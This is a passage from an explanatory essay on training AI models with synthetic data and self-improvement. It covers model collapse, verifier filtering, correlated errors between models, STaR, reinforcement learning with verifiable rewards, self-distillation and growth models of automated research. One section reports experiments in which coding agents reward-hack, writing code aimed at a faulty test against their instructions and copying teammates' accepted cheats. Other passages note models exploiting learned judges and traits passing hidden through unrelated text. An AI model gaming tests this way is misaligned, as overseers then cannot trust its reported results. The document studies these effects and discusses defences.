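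Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic for model outputs to replace earlier pretraining data, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They don't expect loss to rise catastrophically in frontier models, but they do expect models to lose some rare data and cannot say how much. Schaeffer also worked on the study whose results favoured adding data, so this assessment isn't independent, but labs do keep their old datasets.

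Models can still collapse when old data is kept. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, given standard assumptions and enough samples in each generation. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

The main opposing result comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which finds that collapse generally persists in any mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. It also finds that collapse is worse in larger models when the synthetic data differs a lot from the real data. But the paper's comparison holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. For a lab that has used up its good text, the alternative to synthetic text is instead repeating old text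 or training on less.

Kang and colleagues, whose experiments on rewritten web pages came up earlier, tested the prediction on language models. They extrapolated from their training runs to estimate the lowest loss each mixture of web and synthetic text could reach with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture had a lower estimated loss than web text alone. Rephrased pages showed no sign of collapse, but textbook-style text gave poorer results, much as the theory predicts. However, the study covered only one generation, and its web text was unfiltered.

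AI-written text makes up a growing share of the web, though the older text is still there. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from archived crawls and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. This count includes pages that people wrote and a model revised, so it overstates how much text models wrote from scratch. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most central websites and 27.5% on the least central, so developers who favour well-connected sites would collect less of this text.

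Post-training is closer to replacement. Models wrote the answers in most of the fine-tuning datasets described earlier, and developers have little reason to keep an old teacher's answers once a better teacher is available. A chain of students could in principle drift as OPT-125m did. Real chains have two protections the experiment lacked. Developers regularly start again from a new base model pretrained largely on human text, and reinforcement learning adds information about which answers are right.

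Synthetic text can replace web text entirely if it is based on human writing. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs, even after those models had further training on questions and answers.

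Prompting one large model with different instructions produced a narrow range of phrasings, so the developers varied the text by randomly choosing the type, difficulty, style and intended reader of each question. The text generators had learned from a frontier model's answers, so part of the advantage comes from ordinary distillation. The finished model lagged on tests of broad web knowledge, which its limited set of articles could not provide.

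So far, collapse seems to slow progress only slightly for labs that keep human text in their data. It mainly skews progress towards common cases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities may suffer first, because their text is often in the tails of the data distribution. Average benchmark scores could still rise while this happened.

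Shumailov and colleagues also predicted a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected web text before models wrote much of it. That would help leaders stay ahead of followers, but the advantage is probably modest because Common Crawl, the archive that Visokay and colleagues used, is public and includes pages from well before ChatGPT.

### How much filtering helps

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They usually filter it with a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset worked much better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset.

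*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies when filtering synthetic data with a verifier helps, again using linear regression. Filtering removes some of the noise but adds any bias the verifier has. Whether the next model improves depends on the number of synthetic examples, the size of that bias and how strictly the verifier selects.

Suppose a model's answers are 60% right, 30% wrong in ways the verifier detects and 10% wrong in a way it always misses. After filtering, 60 of every 70 remaining answers are right. A student that reproduces them perfectly is therefore right about 86% of the time, and the rest of its answers are wrong in the way the verifier misses. Filtering the student's answers with the same verifier removes nothing, so a second student trained on them would be no more accurate.

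*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues more generally that verification redirects collapse instead of eliminating it, because over many generations the training data converges towards whatever the verifier prefers. The advantage is that developers can measure how far the verifier is from the truth by testing it on difficult examples kept out of training.

Filtering therefore helps a lot in preventing a slowdown, but it can misdirect progress if every generation of models relies on the same flawed check. It also can't restore rare material that the model no longer produces, because a filter only chooses among the answers it receives.

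### When different models make the same mistakes

Learning from several labs' models reduces errors only if the models make different mistakes, as in the earlier majority-vote example. Current evidence suggests that their mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting models as similar just because both are usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

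Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made no real difference. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because every forecaster gets surprising events wrong.

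A short formula shows how much this reduces the value of a second opinion. If *m* forecasters have errors with the same variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, then averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance:

remaining share = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *m*

| Number of forecasters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
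| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 77% |

Combining forecasts from three models with the measured correlation reduces the error variance by 15%, compared with 53% for three typical people. No number of similar models could reduce it by more than 23%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the figures may differ for newer models or for subjects other than forecasting.

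Similar mistakes also weaken the common practice of using one model to judge another. For example, a model might get 20 out of 100 four-option questions wrong and be judged by an equally accurate model that approves any answer it would have given itself. If the judge's mistakes are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, it approves only about one of the 20 wrong answers. If it would have made the same mistake on half of them, it approves 10. Training on the approved answers then passes the shared mistakes on to the next model.

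Neither study shows why the models are so alike. The models train on much of the same web text, which could explain most of the similarity, and distillation between labs is another plausible cause. If distillation does contribute, it reduces how much labs can learn from each other, because a model trained on a rival's outputs is less able to correct that rival's mistakes. A student far behind its teacher still gains as much as before, so the loss is mainly among frontier labs, which would need each other's models to be right about different things.

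### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A teacher model can sometimes pass on a preference through text with no visible connection to that preference. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely followed the 2025 study's four-step design.

1. The teacher's instructions tell it that it loves cats, for example.
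2. It continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instructions about cats, and then ask for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favorite animal far more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues saw this when teacher and student started from the same model, or from models with closely matched parameters, but generally not when they started from different models. One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so making certain numbers more probable also makes "cat" more probable. A model with different parameters would presumably have different entanglements. Another group found that the effect depends on the few tokens where teacher and student would have predicted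 differently, and that it disappears when training ignores those tokens.

Nief and colleagues replicated subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

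The transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. In one case, the researchers trained a Qwen student with a standard instruction that called it ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same instruction, up to 98% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. Without the instruction, about 13% did. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves 9% of the time.

These limits make subliminal learning unlikely between rival labs, whose models start from different parameters. It is more plausible within a lab that distils specialists into a copy of their common base model, or between companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model. But the replication used models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains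 models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the LoRA explanation applies there.

A preference for wolves doesn't affect how fast AI improves, but a hidden tendency to deceive or cheat could misdirect a student model's development. If the training text were only numbers, checking it for that tendency wouldn't help.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also copy each other without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

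Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Its instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task properly. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

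Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of everyone's previous code, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, but the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

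Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. They could learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system had accepted any cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

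Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But this happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used for the networks, and on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task or the version.

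All of this imitation happened within a task, without any change to the models' parameters, and the habit faded once the context was gone. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

This kind of cheating misdirects work more than it slows it down. A team of agents may pass every visible test with code that is wrong, so measured progress exceeds real progress. The cheating could last longer if developers trained on the agents' accepted work, because that work would include cheats along with honest solutions. Vaid leaves open whether such training would make the cheating permanent. A developer could avoid the problem by accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't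 see.

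## Self-improvement when answers can be checked

By the data processing inequality, a model that trains only on its own output can't learn facts about the world that it didn't already contain. But if something outside the model checks the answers, each verdict adds information. If the model gets a certain kind of problem right half the time, a reliable verdict on one attempt carries one bit. The verdict carries about 0.72 bits if the model is right one time in five, and only 0.08 bits if it is right one time in a hundred, because the verdict is then nearly always the same.

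The other source is computation, such as working out the prime factors of 2,491. If an answer took a lot of computation to find, training the next model on it saves that model from repeating the computation.

### Generate, check and train

The basic loop has four steps.

1. The model writes attempts at many problems.
2. A verifier checks them.
3. The developer discards the attempts that fail and trains a model on the rest.
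4. The new model starts again at step 1.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with correct answers, but only about ten examples of written-out reasoning. GPT-J wrote reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. In each round they trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on the latest model's successful attempts.

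On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a few reasoning examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. With the loop, it reached 68.8% but then stalled, because it got no training signal from problems it never solved. For those problems, the researchers showed the model the right answer, asked it for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had needed no hint. This raised the score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times as large.

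The loop needs some successes to start, and GPT-2 was too weak to get going even on addition. The loop also works badly when bad reasoning often leads to a right answer, as with yes-or-no questions. When Zelikman and colleagues made the attempts more varied to find more successes, they mostly got more lucky guesses, and the resulting models were worse.

### How a verifier's errors set the limit

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 20 are right. The verifier passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so 19 right answers and 8 wrong ones remain. About 70% of the kept answers are right. In general, if a share *p* of the attempts is right, and the verifier passes a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones:

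share of kept answers that are right = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table keeps *t* at 95% and varies the other two.

| Wrong answers that pass | Kept answers that are right, if 20% of attempts are | Kept answers that are right, if 1% of attempts are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 2% |
| 10% | 70% | 9% |
| 1% | 96% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 91% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones. If only 1% of the model's answers are right, a verifier that passes all of those and 10% of the wrong ones produces training data that is about 91% wrong. Rejecting right answers does less harm. If a verifier passed half the right answers and no wrong ones, the training data would contain no wrong answers, but the developer would need about twice as many attempts to collect the same amount.

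More rounds with the same verifier help only if its mistakes are random. In that case, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by *t* / *f*, which is 9.5 in the first example. If each new model reproduces the kept answers exactly, accuracy goes from 20% to 70%, then 96%, then 99.5%. But if the verifier always passes the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 70% after the first round, as with the flawed check described earlier.

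### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

STaR discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now the standard method for mathematics and code, also trains on them. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, directly from a pretrained base model, without any examples of reasoning.

For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, and each attempt gets a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

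If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87. Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

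R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems over 10,400 training steps, with 32 problems in each step. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took a vote among 16 answers. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, though DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and a required format.

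DeepSeek checked mathematics against known answers and code against test cases. It avoided neural network judges for these tasks because it had found that models in large training runs learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. Almost no wrong answers pass under fixed rules, though for mathematics the rules check only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding right answers isn't enough to make the written reasoning checkable, or to make the answer depend on it. A later model that trains on this reasoning may therefore learn steps that contributed nothing to the answer.

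### When the model is its own verifier

Some developers have the model judge its own answers, which works only if it can recognise a right answer more often than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this as the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

In the first example above, the gap is about 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues had base models of up to 72 billion parameters write 128 answers to each question and then judge them. The smallest models had no gap or a negative one, so filtering didn't help. With some ways of judging, the gap, measured as a share of the improvement still possible, grew steadily with pretraining compute.

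The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, filtering changed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's accuracy of 41% by less than one percentage point. A model that hasn't learned who won a race can't check an answer about it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a grid reliably.

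Repeatedly training on the filtered answers closed the gap within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts also fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones.

They also had one model judge another's answers. The gap was larger when the judge was stronger and smaller when the model writing the answers was stronger. A developer could therefore benefit from a rival's better model even by using it only as a judge, but the benefit would shrink as the developer's own model caught up.

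*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains why training without outside feedback can work, through a process it calls sharpening. A model's most probable answers are often its best, but the model doesn't reliably produce them. Suppose it begins an answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it splits evenly between two continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 30%. After "B" it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that picks the more probable word at each step starts with "A" and misses its most probable answer. In the worst case, finding that answer can take an impractical amount of computation, although computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Sharpening trains the model to produce, in one attempt, the answer it would have ranked highest after a long search.

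To test this, Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model considered most probable. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but it didn't always beat picking the most probable word at each step. The improvement usually levelled off after 10 or 20 answers, and sometimes reversed, because short answers tend to be more probable than long, careful ones. After fine-tuning on the selected answers, some models showed a similar improvement while generating only one answer per question.

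Sharpening stops once the model always gives its top-ranked answer. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong every time. The models in the experiment answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 attempts, so a better verifier could have found many more correct answers.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning uses an outside verifier, so it isn't limited to the answers that a model already ranks highest. Researchers disagree about whether it goes beyond those answers in practice. The usual test compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on pass@*k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, pass@1 should rise but pass@*k* for a large *k* should not.

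*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

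Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They also found that training left much of the base model's ability unused. With each of the six training methods they compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

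Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns but current reinforcement learning can't. However, R1 started from a far larger base model, so the distilled model may only have learned what that larger model could already do.

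*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require using tools over several turns. In 36 of the 42 pairings of model and benchmark, extra attempts helped the post-trained model less than the base model, relative to how much each could still improve. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model completed over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version completed 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model completed on every attempt from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never completed from 12% to 44%.

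These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The models' developers haven't fully disclosed their training methods, which may include supervised fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a more forgiving way to call tools and turned off extended reasoning in the post-trained ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a much smaller test, with 30 problems. The base model solved 20 within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. Because of this result, the development team cancelled a planned longer run, but it notes that it hadn't tested recipes designed for prolonged training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one such recipe, ProRL, kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaued on others.

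The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know everything the model has learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another might replace "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then gave the model problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each.

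After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them on new problems. Training only on successful attempts, as STaR does, worked faster at first and then levelled off. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and this training copies that step along with the rest. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that appear more often in failures become less probable. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could produce short solutions that the starting version rarely produced in 1,024.

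Other research also suggests that models can learn to combine old skills in new ways through reinforcement learning. In the number game Countdown, players must combine given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that trained models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures.

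*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Some models also trained on a few examples that combined the operations. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

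| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Even models that knew both operations perfectly benefited from reinforcement learning only if they sometimes solved a whole problem by chance, because otherwise there was no success to reward. Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough. Training also raised the share of problems that models could solve in 64 attempts if they began with a few successes, while models that began near the top mostly became more dependable, as Yue and colleagues also found.

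Reinforcement learning can therefore extend a model's abilities, but only from problems it already solves occasionally. Qu tested only small models on simple tasks, and it is less clear how often larger models face problems they can't learn from on their own. If the pattern holds, even a few worked examples from another model could help a lot, because they can make such problems learnable. A follower can get these examples from a leader's model, while the leader has to get them from people, a long search, or a curriculum of gradually harder problems, which is the remedy that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes.

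### Models that set their own problems

A model can also write the problems it trains on. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes short programs with inputs, and a computer runs them to find the outputs and reject programs that don't work. The same model must then predict an output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Running the code provides the correct answers, so the training needs none from people or another model.

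*LongZero* (2026) describes how R-Zero trains a challenger that writes problems together with a solver that answers them. The challenger has to keep adjusting the difficulty as the solver improves, because checking an answer gives the most information when the solver is right about half the time.

These methods solve the shortage of problems, but they still need a reliable way to check answers. Hard problems also don't always teach a model something useful, as with the rows of cells whose behaviour a model couldn't distinguish from randomness. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools. It adapts the approach to agents that can search for information, and reports that these agents match or beat those trained on curated questions and answers.

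### Self-distillation with the answer as a hint

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the answer, as STaR does, but uses it more efficiently. One model serves as both teacher and student. The student gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also has a full solution in its prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher's only advantage is the solution. The table gives the average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

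| Qwen3 model | Before | Fine-tuning on the solutions | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| 4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| 1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.4 |

The improvements were small, and self-distillation did no better than reinforcement learning for the smallest model. Self-distillation's main advantage is efficiency. Zhao and colleagues report that the student had to generate only an eighth to a quarter as many tokens as in reinforcement learning.

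The name overstates how much the model teaches itself, because a stronger model had written the solutions. The teacher was a fixed copy of the starting model, which made training more stable but meant the teacher didn't improve along with the student. To use the method, a frontier lab needs solutions that its best model can't yet find reliably.

### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether models can go beyond what they learned, because a new proof can't have come from the training text. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as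 saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

A checker that works step by step makes long proofs much easier to find. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will write the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts. If a checker confirms each step before the model continues, the model needs only about 40 attempts at single steps. Even a model whose training had only made existing skills more dependable could reach new results this way. A new proof found this way shows that AI can produce new knowledge, but it doesn't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, which is about what the base model could have done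 with enough attempts.

OpenAI's results from the month before show the scale of such work and the value of an easy check. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

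About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A computer can check those roughly 325 papers for slips such as a wrong sign, and a lab could use the proofs as training data almost immediately. Experts have to read the other 400 or so.

### Where checking is expensive

Few fields have anything like a proof checker. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" where the right answer is ambiguous. If experts charged $50 to judge each attempt at a legal argument or a business plan, judging as many attempts as R1-Zero made would cost about $266 million. Experiments in medicine or materials science can give a clear result, but each one may take weeks.

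The cheaper option is a model trained to predict human judgements. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers to make R1 more helpful. But in the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used rewards from such models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit their mistakes.

Skills learned on problems with easily checked answers may also help with other tasks, but the evidence is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. It also cites a finding that reasoning learned through verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

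## Whether improvements compound across generations

The third premise requires improvements to compound, meaning that each model makes the next improvement easier or quicker. Steady gains, however large, don't qualify. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a "recursive gain" means that a new system, built with the old one's help, needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same effort. Self-improvement is fully recursive only if such gains continue from each system to the next.

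Progress can also speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last. If the next improvement needs twice as much research as the last one, but AI agents let a lab do three times as much research a month, it takes two-thirds as long.

A better model can write better training data, and its successor then learns from those outputs. AI agents can also do research by writing code, running experiments and proposing changes to training methods. That would speed up a lab's work even if no model trained on another model's text. Evidence of automated research therefore doesn't show that models gain from training on each other's outputs.

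People call both of these recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong the effect has to be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help to improve it. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened yet. So an executive who says that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean only that a model's capabilities are helping to improve it.

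### Iterated distillation and amplification

In the late 2010s, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described iterated distillation and amplification, a three-step scheme by which a model could keep learning from improved versions of its own answers.

1. Amplification spends extra compute to get better answers than the model gives directly. In Christiano's version, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers.
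2. Distillation trains a model to give the better answers directly, without the extra work.
3. The new model replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

Christiano's purpose was safety. He hoped that a system could become very capable this way while people still directed every round.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the usual example of the loop working. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through many possible continuations found better ones, and the network then trained to predict the results of the search. At the end of training, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search, so the extra compute used for search still helped a great deal after many rounds.

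A round succeeds only if the extra compute produces better answers and training preserves most of the improvement. For the loop to continue, the new model must also benefit from extra compute about as much as the old one did. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a model's score and each later round adds 60% as much as the one before. The total improvement then approaches a limit of 25 points. If every round adds 10 points, progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if each round adds more than the one before.

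Go has an advantage over most subjects because its rules determine who won. In experiments by Song and colleagues, language models that judged their own answers stopped improving within two or three rounds.

Current training shares much of this structure. Long reasoning is a form of amplification, and so is voting among many answers, which made R1-Zero more accurate. Training the next model on cleaned-up reasoning, as gwern described, is distillation. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each model helps generate training data for the next, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

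In Christiano's scheme a person splits up the questions, but labs instead rely mainly on automatic checks and rewards. They also regularly start again from a new base model, often with more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much of a generation's improvement came from its predecessor's data. A lab could test this by training copies of one base model on data from several successive teachers and checking whether the improvements shrink or grow.

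In the experiments described earlier, larger models were hardly better than small ones at rewriting web pages, but a stronger teacher did help with mathematical reasoning. Even in mathematics, a gain from one stronger teacher doesn't show that the next would bring an equally large gain.

### A growth model for automated research

Economists often describe research with a simple equation. Let *S* be the quality of a lab's software, such as how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute, and let *E* be research effort. Then the speed at which software improves is:

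d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *k* is a constant, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the effort makes research only 62% faster, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, *β*, measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better. With *β* = 1, a constant effort adds the same amount to *S* each year, so the percentage growth rate falls.

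If AI does the research, better software provides more or better researchers on the same chips, so effort grows in proportion to *S*. Substituting *S* for *E* and dividing by *S* gives:

growth rate = constant × *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up only if *λ* exceeds *β*. With *β* = 1, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 0.81 if *λ* = 0.7, and by 1.15 if *λ* = 1.2. The table shows how long each doubling of *S* takes if the first takes 12 months.

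| Doubling | *λ* = 0.7 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 78.0 | 12 | 3.4 |

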